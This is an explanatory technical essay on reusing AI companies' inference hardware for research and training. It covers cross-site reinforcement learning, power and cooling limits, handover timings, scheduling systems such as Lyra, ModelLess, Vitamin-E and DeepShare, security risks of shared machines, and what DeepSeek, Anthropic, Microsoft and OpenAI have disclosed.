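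Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, spread its rollouts even more widely. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on clusters across three continents, also with weight updates sent through cloud storage. The model scored 81.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 72.7 per cent for the model it started from. It learned despite the distance, though a run at a single site might have done slightly better.

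Inside a data centre, compression matters less. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a system from Moonshot that updates a trillion-parameter model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. Between sites, engineers can also hide the transfer time by sending updates while rollouts continue. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes streaming the changes this way through regional relays, over links of up to 10 gigabits a second. To find the changes, the trainer must usually keep a complete old copy of the weights for comparison. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) presents a method that avoids that copy and sends the same updates directly within a cluster or through shared storage between clusters.

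Even the training half can be split between sites. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their compression with DiLoCo and tested it on maths problems with four models. The combination matched ordinary DiLoCo and cut each exchange for a 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. They believe this was the first demonstration of DiLoCo-style reinforcement learning with language models, so there is much less evidence for it than for scattered rollouts.

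### Fairwater's dedicated network

Microsoft is building faster links between sites, using dedicated optical fibre to connect a group of data centres that includes its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the US in a year. The network also connects older supercomputers, so operators can send pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or synthetic data generation to whichever site suits the job.

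Some of this capacity is for single runs that span sites. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says that the largest models now need several data centres and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" at smaller scales. If two sites trained a trillion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism, each would send about 2 TB of gradients per step. That would take 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, or 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits a second. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the bandwidth between its sites.

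For most research, the network inside each site is more useful than the network between sites. Every Fairwater GPU has an 800-gigabit connection to the others, and a site can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one cluster. If Microsoft serves customers from such a site, it can move the chips to training without the network slowing the work much. It couldn't do this at a site with a few racks and an ordinary internet connection.

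### The power limit

Some sites with suitable chips and good networks still can't train on all their chips at once, because training draws power differently from inference. The best measurements come from *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), which studied production clusters at a large cloud provider. The percentages are shares of provisioned power, the amount the operator has set aside for the servers.

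| | Training | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest swing within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

During a training step, all the GPUs compute at once and then wait for one another's gradients. In tests on single servers, power between steps fell to 75, 50 or 20 per cent of the GPU's rated maximum, depending on the model. Inference power also spikes, because prefill can push a GPU to its rated maximum or beyond. But servers receive prompts at different times, so the spikes mostly average out across a cluster.

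Operators can use the spare power to install more servers. In a simulation by Patel and colleagues, an inference cluster could hold 30 per cent more servers with minimal loss of performance if software slowed some of them during rare peaks. A site with these extra servers would have trouble running training.

Suppose a site has 10 megawatts, enough for 100 groups of servers by the normal rules, and its operator installs 130. During inference they peak at about 10.3 megawatts, which a little throttling can bring under the limit. If all 130 trained at once, they would peak at about 12.6 megawatts. The operator could switch off 27 groups and lose about a fifth of the computing power, but slowing the chips would lose less. Patel and colleagues found that lower clock speeds reduced peak server power by 22 per cent for two of their models, while training slowed by only 10 per cent. The same power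 reduction would bring the site down to 9.8 megawatts. The measurements come from Nvidia's A100 generation, so figures for current chips may differ.

The swings are a separate problem, because the site's electrical equipment may not be able to handle them. A 37.5 per cent swing at this site is 3.75 megawatts in two seconds, compared with 0.9 for inference. At larger sites, the swings can also affect the grid. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that repeated swings can match the natural frequencies of generator shafts and long transmission lines, and in the worst case damage the shafts and lines. In the training job they measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's demand can change, as well as its total demand.

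Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, tested three remedies:

- **Filler work.** Software gives a GPU extra matrix multiplications whenever its activity drops. This slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but it wastes energy and takes up a lot of processor time for monitoring.
- **Power smoothing in the GPU.** Nvidia's GB200 can hold its power above a set floor and limit how fast it rises or falls. With the floor at 90 per cent of rated power, a simulated training job used 10.5 per cent more energy. Short peaks can still reach 110 per cent, so this can't satisfy a utility that allows swings of only 10 per cent.
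- **Batteries or capacitors in each rack.** These charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute. They waste little energy, but they cost more and need new hardware.

They recommend combining energy storage in the racks with power smoothing in the GPUs, which handles the large changes in power when a job starts or stops. A company could install new software on a serving cluster within days, but adding energy storage to every rack would take much longer.

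Small experiments put less strain on the power supply than one large run. If 100 racks each train a different model, their steps won't line up, and the swing in their combined power draw, relative to total power, should be about a tenth as large as when all 100 work together. Average power is still higher than for inference, so a packed site would have to slow some chips. A site built for serving can usually power agents and rollouts without changes.

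### Air-cooled racks in existing buildings

A site's cooling limits what a company can install there later. Microsoft's Fairwater racks draw about 140 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling. Many older telecom and colocation buildings have spare space and power but can't take such racks without expensive changes. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled inference racks for these buildings. SambaNova's vice president Anton McGonnell says that new GPU racks can need 120 to 250 kilowatts and reinforced floors, and that power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. His company benefits if GPU racks seem hard to install, but Microsoft's figure falls within his range.

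At a trade show in November, SambaNova paired its SN50 chip, which handles decode, with Intel GPUs for prefill. A site with this hardware could run research agents or generate rollouts. To add the newest training racks, the owner would have to rebuild the cooling, which could take longer than the research project.

Older GPU servers are a more realistic way to train in these buildings. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server is air-cooled and rated at 6.5 kilowatts, so a room that can cool 20 kilowatts per rack could hold three in each. With 80 GB per GPU, one server can hold the training state of a 40-billion-parameter model, not counting activations. These servers are slow by current standards, but they can run small experiments.

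## Sharing and switching: how capacity moves between customers and research

A site with suitable chips, fast links and enough power can still be busy serving customers. How much research it can do then depends on how often its chips are idle and how quickly software can switch them to research.

Operators can share hardware in three ways. They can lend whole machines to research during quiet hours, lend a group of chips for minutes at a time whenever a service has no requests, or run a research job and a customer service on the same chip. Shorter loans use more of the idle time, but a job that takes a minute to restart gets no work done in a one-minute loan.

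### A handover, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to move a server from customers to research and back.

1. The operator's software stops sending new requests to the server.
2. It deals with the requests that are still running. It can wait for them to finish (draining), abort them and run them again elsewhere, or pause them.
3. It saves the KV caches to host memory or storage, or drops them.
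4. It removes the model's weights from the accelerators' memory.
5. It loads the research job, which may be an agent's model or a training program with its training state.
6. When customers need the server again, it saves the research job's progress, clears the memory and reloads the serving model. It lets requests back in once the model is ready.

Draining takes as long as the longest unfinished answer needs to complete. At 30 tokens a second, an answer with 4,000 tokens left needs more than two minutes. The other steps can be much quicker. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) timed them on a server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs running GLM-5.2, an open model whose weights take up 373 GB.

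| Operation | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Free the GPUs' memory, with a copy of the weights already on the host | 0.9 to 1.1 seconds |
| Free it for the first time, while making that copy | 80 to 108 seconds |
| Reload the weights from host memory | 2.9 to 4.4 seconds |
| Pause running requests and resume them later | 5 to 9 seconds in total |
| Start the model from nothing | 244 to 277 seconds |

Starting a model from scratch is slow because the software has to read the weights from disk, prepare its kernels and warm up. ModelLess avoids this by keeping the serving program running and the weights in host memory, so waking the model only requires copying them. This takes a lot of host memory. In the tests, the two models sharing the server used about 1.5 of its 2 terabytes.

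Saving long caches helps here too, since reloading the cache of a 128,000-token request took less than half a second, while recomputing it took about a minute. Step 6 also needs care, because in one of the tests, requests twice reached a model that was still loading and crashed it.

Training jobs take longer to move. In *Aryl*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 63 seconds to save a job's checkpoint to disk, shut the job down, relaunch it on other servers and load the checkpoint. Their models were small by current standards, and the 840 GB checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take longer to save and load.

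The earlier example of eight quiet hours assumed that the company lost an hour switching in each direction. Even two starts from nothing, the slow case, would take only about nine minutes, or 2 per cent of the eight hours. At a conversion ratio of 0.6, the company would then get 59 per cent of the possible research instead of 45 per cent. With the software ready, nearly all of the remaining loss in an overnight loan comes from the conversion ratio.

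### Lending whole machines: Lyra

*Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of which was called *Aryl*, introduced the idea of lending idle inference servers to training. The system came from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which ran separate clusters for inference and training. Use of the inference GPUs fell to 42 per cent before dawn and rose to 95 per cent in the evening peak, while training jobs waited an average of more than 50 minutes for GPUs.

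In Lyra, the inference cluster controls how many servers it lends and when it reclaims them, so that training never takes capacity that customers need. It lends whole servers so that a training job doesn't slow down a customer's request on the same machine. The training cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, selects which servers to return.

That choice matters because taking back one server interrupts every job that uses it, including the parts of those jobs on other servers. Lyra gives each server a cost:

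**cost of taking back a server = sum over its jobs of 1 ÷ (number of servers the job uses)**

Suppose job A runs on servers 1 and 2, job B on server 3 and job C on server 4. Servers 1 and 2 have a cost of 0.5 each, and servers 3 and 4 have a cost of 1 each. If customers need two servers, Lyra takes server 1 first. This stops job A on both of its servers, so the cost of server 2 falls to zero and Lyra takes it next. Lyra interrupts only one job this way, whereas taking any other pair of servers would have interrupted two.

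Lyra also uses elastic jobs, which can keep running when the number of GPUs changes. They made up about 5 per cent of ByteDance's training jobs but used 36 per cent of the training cluster's resources. When servers are needed for customers again, Lyra first takes back the extra GPUs it gave to elastic jobs, which slows those jobs without stopping them. In *Aryl*'s simulations, this alone supplied about half of the servers requested for the inference cluster.

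Li and colleagues simulated 15 days of ByteDance's workload, with more than 50,000 jobs on 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 inference GPUs. Lyra shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.53 and the average time to finish a job by a factor of 1.48. Elastic scaling accounts for part of the improvement. In the early version of the paper, lending alone cut the average wait from 51 to 37 minutes.

#### What the weaker chips cost

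ByteDance trained mostly on V100s and served customers on T4s, which were much slower and had half the memory. At most 21 per cent of training jobs could run on any type of GPU. To fit a job on T4s, Lyra halved the number of examples that each GPU processed at a time and used more GPUs to compensate. In a test on real hardware, the inference cluster never lent more than three servers at once, and those three were equivalent to about one training server.

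In nine tests, training a single job on a mixture of V100s and T4s was between 5 and 28 per cent slower than the chips' combined speed implied. One job, which trained the language model BERT on 24 V100s and 8 T4s, ran about 22 per cent slower than the estimated speed of the 24 V100s alone, based on a run on 32 V100s. The V100s spent too long waiting for the T4s at each step. These are among the few published measurements of how much speed training loses on serving hardware, and they suggest that an operator should give each job chips of one type.

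Many companies now serve and train on the same GPUs, which removes this problem. It could return if they buy different chips for the two jobs. A company with Google's TPU 8t and 8i, for example, would do better to run separate experiments on each than one experiment across both.

### Lending groups of chips for minutes: ModelLess

Lyra relies on a predictable daily cycle. Ant Group's ModelLess lends chips in the gaps between requests, which suits services that few people use. Shi and colleagues studied a week of requests to 223 such services, which together occupied 1,100 H20s.

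When a service has had no requests for a set time, such as 60 seconds, ModelLess puts its model to sleep and lends its GPUs to another model. When the next request arrives, the borrower leaves and the owner's model wakes up. What happens to the borrower's unfinished work depends on how long its users can wait:

- Batch requests can wait indefinitely, so ModelLess pauses them and resumes them on the same GPUs.
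- Rollouts for reinforcement learning can't wait, because the training GPUs would sit idle. ModelLess sends the prompt and the tokens generated so far to another copy of the model, which continues from there.
- A lower-priority job never interrupts a live customer request.

Most research agents can wait in the same way as batch requests.

In a simulation with a 60-second threshold, ModelLess could lend 38 per cent of the GPUs' time, equivalent to 417 GPUs working continuously. With the best threshold for each service, the share rose to 46 per cent. Without fast switching, if waking a model took four minutes, as it does when starting from scratch, ModelLess could lend less than 8 per cent.

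These shares are upper limits because they assume that all of a service's GPUs fall idle together and that the borrower always has work. They also depend on a loose promise to customers, under which fewer than half of a service's requests may be delayed and very few may time out. If a service may delay no more than one request in ten, the lendable share is 34 per cent, even before subtracting the borrower's switching time. At one request in a hundred, it is 15 per cent.

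Popular services also have fewer gaps than these. A company that serves one model to millions of people always has requests coming in. It can free chips by running fewer copies of the model, as Lyra's inference cluster does, but the whole service will rarely be idle.

#### A four-hour test

Shi and colleagues also ran the system on one server with eight H20s. They replayed 336 requests to a search agent over about four hours. Whenever the agent had been idle for 30 seconds, GLM-5.2 took over all eight GPUs and processed batch requests from a queue, each with 64,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. The GPUs switched back to the search agent 41 times.

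| | Pausing batch requests | Aborting and rerunning them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch requests completed | 375 | 285 |
| Aborted attempts | 0 | 310 |
| Customers' median wait for the first token | 0.18 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest 1% | 10.1 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

Pausing produced 22 per cent more output for the same GPU time, after adjusting for crashes in the other run. Shi and colleagues ran each method only once, so the exact gain is uncertain. The GPUs spent 51.5 per cent of their time computing, compared with an estimated 1 per cent if the search agent had kept the server to itself.

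Most customers noticed nothing, but about 12 per cent of requests waited more than two seconds for the first token. The extra research delayed only customers who sent the first request after a gap. A company could avoid this by keeping one copy of each model loaded and lending the rest of the hardware to research.

#### Why short loans suit agents better than training

The paper tests borrowed GPUs only for inference, but its data on idle time allow an estimate for training. The first three columns of the table come from the simulation, before any limit on customers' delays is applied. The other two are calculated from them, using the 63-second restart time measured at ByteDance.

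| Idle time before lending | Share of GPU time lent | Owner's returns per day | Average loan | Most that restarts could waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 4 minutes | 27% |
| 1 minute | 47.8% | 99 | 7 minutes | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 33 minutes | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 2.3 hours | 1% |

Loans vary widely in length. With a one-minute threshold, the median loan lasts 62 seconds, but 59 per cent of the lent time is in loans of more than an hour. A training job on a single server could therefore use these GPUs reasonably well if the operator waited five minutes before lending them.

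A job that spans several servers would do much worse, because it has to stop when any service needs its server back. If ten services with average loans of seven minutes took their servers back at random, a job using all ten would be interrupted about every 42 seconds. Even with a 30-minute threshold, the job would get only about 14 minutes at a time. Ten agents on the same ten servers would avoid this problem, because interrupting one wouldn't affect the others.

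Training jobs also need to free the GPUs faster than they did at ByteDance. Part of the 63 seconds is spent saving the checkpoint to disk, and a customer would be waiting the whole time. Copying the checkpoint to host memory instead would be quicker. GLM-5.2's weights moved between the host and the GPUs at roughly 100 GB a second, and at that rate an 8-billion-parameter model's 96 GB checkpoint would take about a second. TIDE already moves training state in and out of host memory within each cycle of reinforcement learning, so the method is practical on a single server.

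### Running two jobs on one chip: Vitamin-E

Decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. A training job on the same chip could use them, but it is hard to do this without delaying customers' requests.

An Nvidia GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, 132 of them in an H200. A kernel splits its work into blocks, and the hardware distributes the blocks among the multiprocessors the kernel may use. Nvidia's own sharing tools assign each program a share of the GPU for a long period, so a share can sit idle when its program has little to do. Some research systems adapt faster by cutting kernels into different pieces to fit the free multiprocessors, but this changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

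*Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Vitamin-E, a system that adapts quickly without changing the results. It leaves every kernel exactly as the program submitted it and chooses which group of multiprocessors will run the kernel just before it starts. On a smaller group, the kernel needs more rounds to finish, but each block does the same additions in the same order.

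A research result is hard to reproduce if it depends on what customers were doing at the time. When Yang and colleagues repeated one step of text generation 100 times while changing how kernels were split, the model chose a different token five times. With Vitamin-E, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical. Tests with VeXact showed that small numerical differences of this kind can also destabilise reinforcement learning.

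Vitamin-E protects response times by reserving some multiprocessors for customers' requests. When it predicts that a request will soon need more, for instance because the request's data are already on the way to the GPU, it stops assigning new training kernels to the multiprocessors the request will use. It also prepares possible groups of multiprocessors in advance. Creating a group on demand raised the time for one matrix multiplication from about 0.4 to 2.1 milliseconds, while using a prepared one added less than 1 per cent.

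Yang and colleagues used Vitamin-E, a GPU-sharing system, to run small training jobs alongside language-model inference on a single H20. Compared with other sharing systems, it cut the delay of the slowest 1 per cent of requests by 8 to 58 per cent and ran the training jobs 1.05 to 1.36 times as fast. These comparisons don't show how much slower inference was than it would have been alone on the GPU.

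The training jobs, which used BERT and the image classifier ResNet, were also much smaller than current research experiments. Vitamin-E can't yet use CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that speeds up inference by launching a recorded sequence of kernels together, and its tests ran with the feature turned off. A company that had to give up CUDA Graphs might lose some of the capacity it gained from sharing.

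Memory is also a limit, because both jobs have to fit in HBM at the same time. Shi and colleagues point out that a 373 GB model spread over eight 141 GB GPUs takes a third of each one's memory, which customers' KV caches could otherwise use. The training state of an 8-billion-parameter model would take only 16 GB per GPU, or 11 per cent, plus activations. Sharing a chip is therefore most practical for small experiments. Rollouts are easier to fit if they can use a model already in the chip's memory.

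### Why some idle chips stay idle

An operator can't lend every idle chip, because customer demand can rise faster than it can stop research jobs. ByteDance's inference GPUs were 65 per cent occupied on average and 95 per cent at the peak. If the operator always kept 5 per cent free, it could lend 30 per cent to research on average and 53 per cent at the quietest time. It could also lend some of the reserve, but only to work that it can pause in seconds, such as research agents.

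Free chips may also be scattered in groups too small to be useful. Imagine 16 racks of 72 chips, each running seven copies of a model that needs eight chips. Each rack has 16 free chips, so the operator has 256 in all, but an experiment that needs a whole rack can't start. If the operator packed up to nine copies into each rack, all 112 would fit in 13 racks and leave three empty. This takes planning, because customers' requests have to move first. ModelLess helps by sending new requests to copies that are already busy, so that others can go to sleep.

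Packing can still leave GPUs idle. In the four-hour test, the search agent needed only four of the server's eight GPUs, but GLM-5.2 needed all eight, so the other four were idle whenever the search agent was active.

The same kind of waste can occur among research teams. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a university cluster whose 219 GPUs were busy only 19.8 per cent of the time, although short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes to start. Each group had a fixed monthly quota, and once a group had used it up, its jobs waited even if another group's GPUs were free. A company that hands its serving chips to research under fixed quotas could lose much of the benefit in the same way.

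DeepShare lets teams borrow unused quota as long as the owner can get it back. For each team, it calculates:

**assurance = guaranteed GPUs the team has ÷ the smaller of its quota and its current demand**

A team that has a quota of 100 GPUs and needs 80 but has only 40 gets a score of 0.5. DeepShare serves the teams with the lowest scores first and interrupts borrowers if necessary. In simulations, it raised average GPU use to 71 per cent, 29.5 per cent higher than under the best comparable scheduler. *Resilience-Aware Elastic Scaling for Cloud-Native Online DL Training on Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including engineers at Tencent, also proposes leasing capacity between tenants to fill the quiet hours of the day.

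### Unreleased models on customers' machines

Serving machines process requests from outside the company, so they are more exposed to attackers than an isolated research cluster. If a company ran its next model on them, someone who broke in through the serving software might be able to copy the model's weights. Research code would be at risk too, and it can be valuable because it may contain methods that would work on a competitor's models.

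Sharing hardware with research also puts customers' data at risk. Their prompts and documents pass through the chips' memory, the host's memory and sometimes local drives. A research job could accidentally read data the serving software left there, or an agent exploring the machine could find it. Research agents write and run their own code, so an operator shouldn't trust their jobs with customers' data.

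Lending whole machines makes both risks easier to control. The operator can erase the memory and local drives at each handover, give the research job its own passwords and network, and restart the machine with clean software. These steps would add minutes to an overnight loan. Since the H100, Nvidia's GPUs have also supported confidential computing, which encrypts data so that other software on the host can't read it.

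Shorter loans conflict with these precautions. ModelLess switches in seconds because it leaves sleeping models in the host's memory, along with the contents of any paused requests. If it erased that memory each time, it would have to start each model from scratch, and the lendable share would fall to about 8 per cent. On a shared chip, the research job and the customer's request are in the same memory at the same time. Vitamin-E doesn't separate tenants, and Yang and colleagues leave that to other tools.

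A company can avoid part of the problem by limiting which research runs on borrowed machines. Agents that run an already released model have no secret weights to protect, though their code and results may still be sensitive. A company might therefore use short loans for those agents and run experiments on unreleased models only on machines fully withdrawn from customer use.

### What companies have done

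DeepSeek has given the most specific account of moving serving machines to research. In early 2025, it said that it ran inference on all its nodes during the day and on fewer at night, when the rest went to research and training. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours at the end of February. Inference for the V3 and R1 models used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average, and each node had eight H800 GPUs.

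The difference is 51.25 nodes, or 18 per cent of the peak. If DeepSeek gave all that capacity to research, its researchers had the equivalent of 410 GPUs running around the clock, or 9,840 GPU-hours a day. At the speed DeepSeek reached when it trained V3, that would train two of the 7-billion-parameter models in the earlier table every day. At $2 per GPU-hour, the capacity was worth about $20,000 a day.

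Because the spare time came mostly at night, the number of GPUs free at once was probably larger. If inference had stayed at its peak for 16 hours a day and dropped for the other eight, DeepSeek would have had 154 nodes, or about 1,230 GPUs, free at night. That many GPUs could finish a run of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of a very large training run, in about eight nights.

DeepSeek's hardware was unusually suitable for this because the company had trained V3 on the same kind of GPU and in the same number formats. The conversion ratio for the chips was therefore probably close to 1. But DeepSeek didn't say what research it ran at night, how long the handovers took or how many of the freed nodes were used. One day of data is also weak evidence about the rest of the year, and a company with customers in every time zone would have smaller swings in demand.

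Anthropic uses a wider range of chips: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, all of which can train models. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, said in May 2026 that the company uses the three platforms interchangeably for research, internal work and customers, and that making this possible took years of software work.

Rao's statement is good evidence that one company can do all its work on each of three different kinds of chip. It is weaker evidence about switching, because it would still be true if Anthropic had separate TPU clusters for research and for customers. Rao gave no figures for how much capacity moves, how quickly, or how much speed it loses. The software work took years, and companies that adopt a new inference chip could face similar work, although coding agents can now do much of it faster.

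Microsoft told investors that it designs its fleet to be "fungible," and the network that links its Fairwater sites to older supercomputers supports that claim. But Microsoft rents out much of its capacity, and to a cloud company "fungible" partly means being able to find another customer for a machine. Microsoft hasn't published how well its serving clusters train models. Both companies also have a reason to stress flexibility, because investors worry that they are buying too much hardware.

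In March 2025, OpenAI moved capacity the other way, from research to customers, when its new image generator drew more users than it could serve. This shows that OpenAI's software could reassign chips at short notice, but it doesn't show that serving chips can do research. Research clusters have everything that serving needs, but a serving cluster may lack the memory, links or software for training. Any chips that OpenAI returned to research when demand eased were going back to the work it had bought them for.
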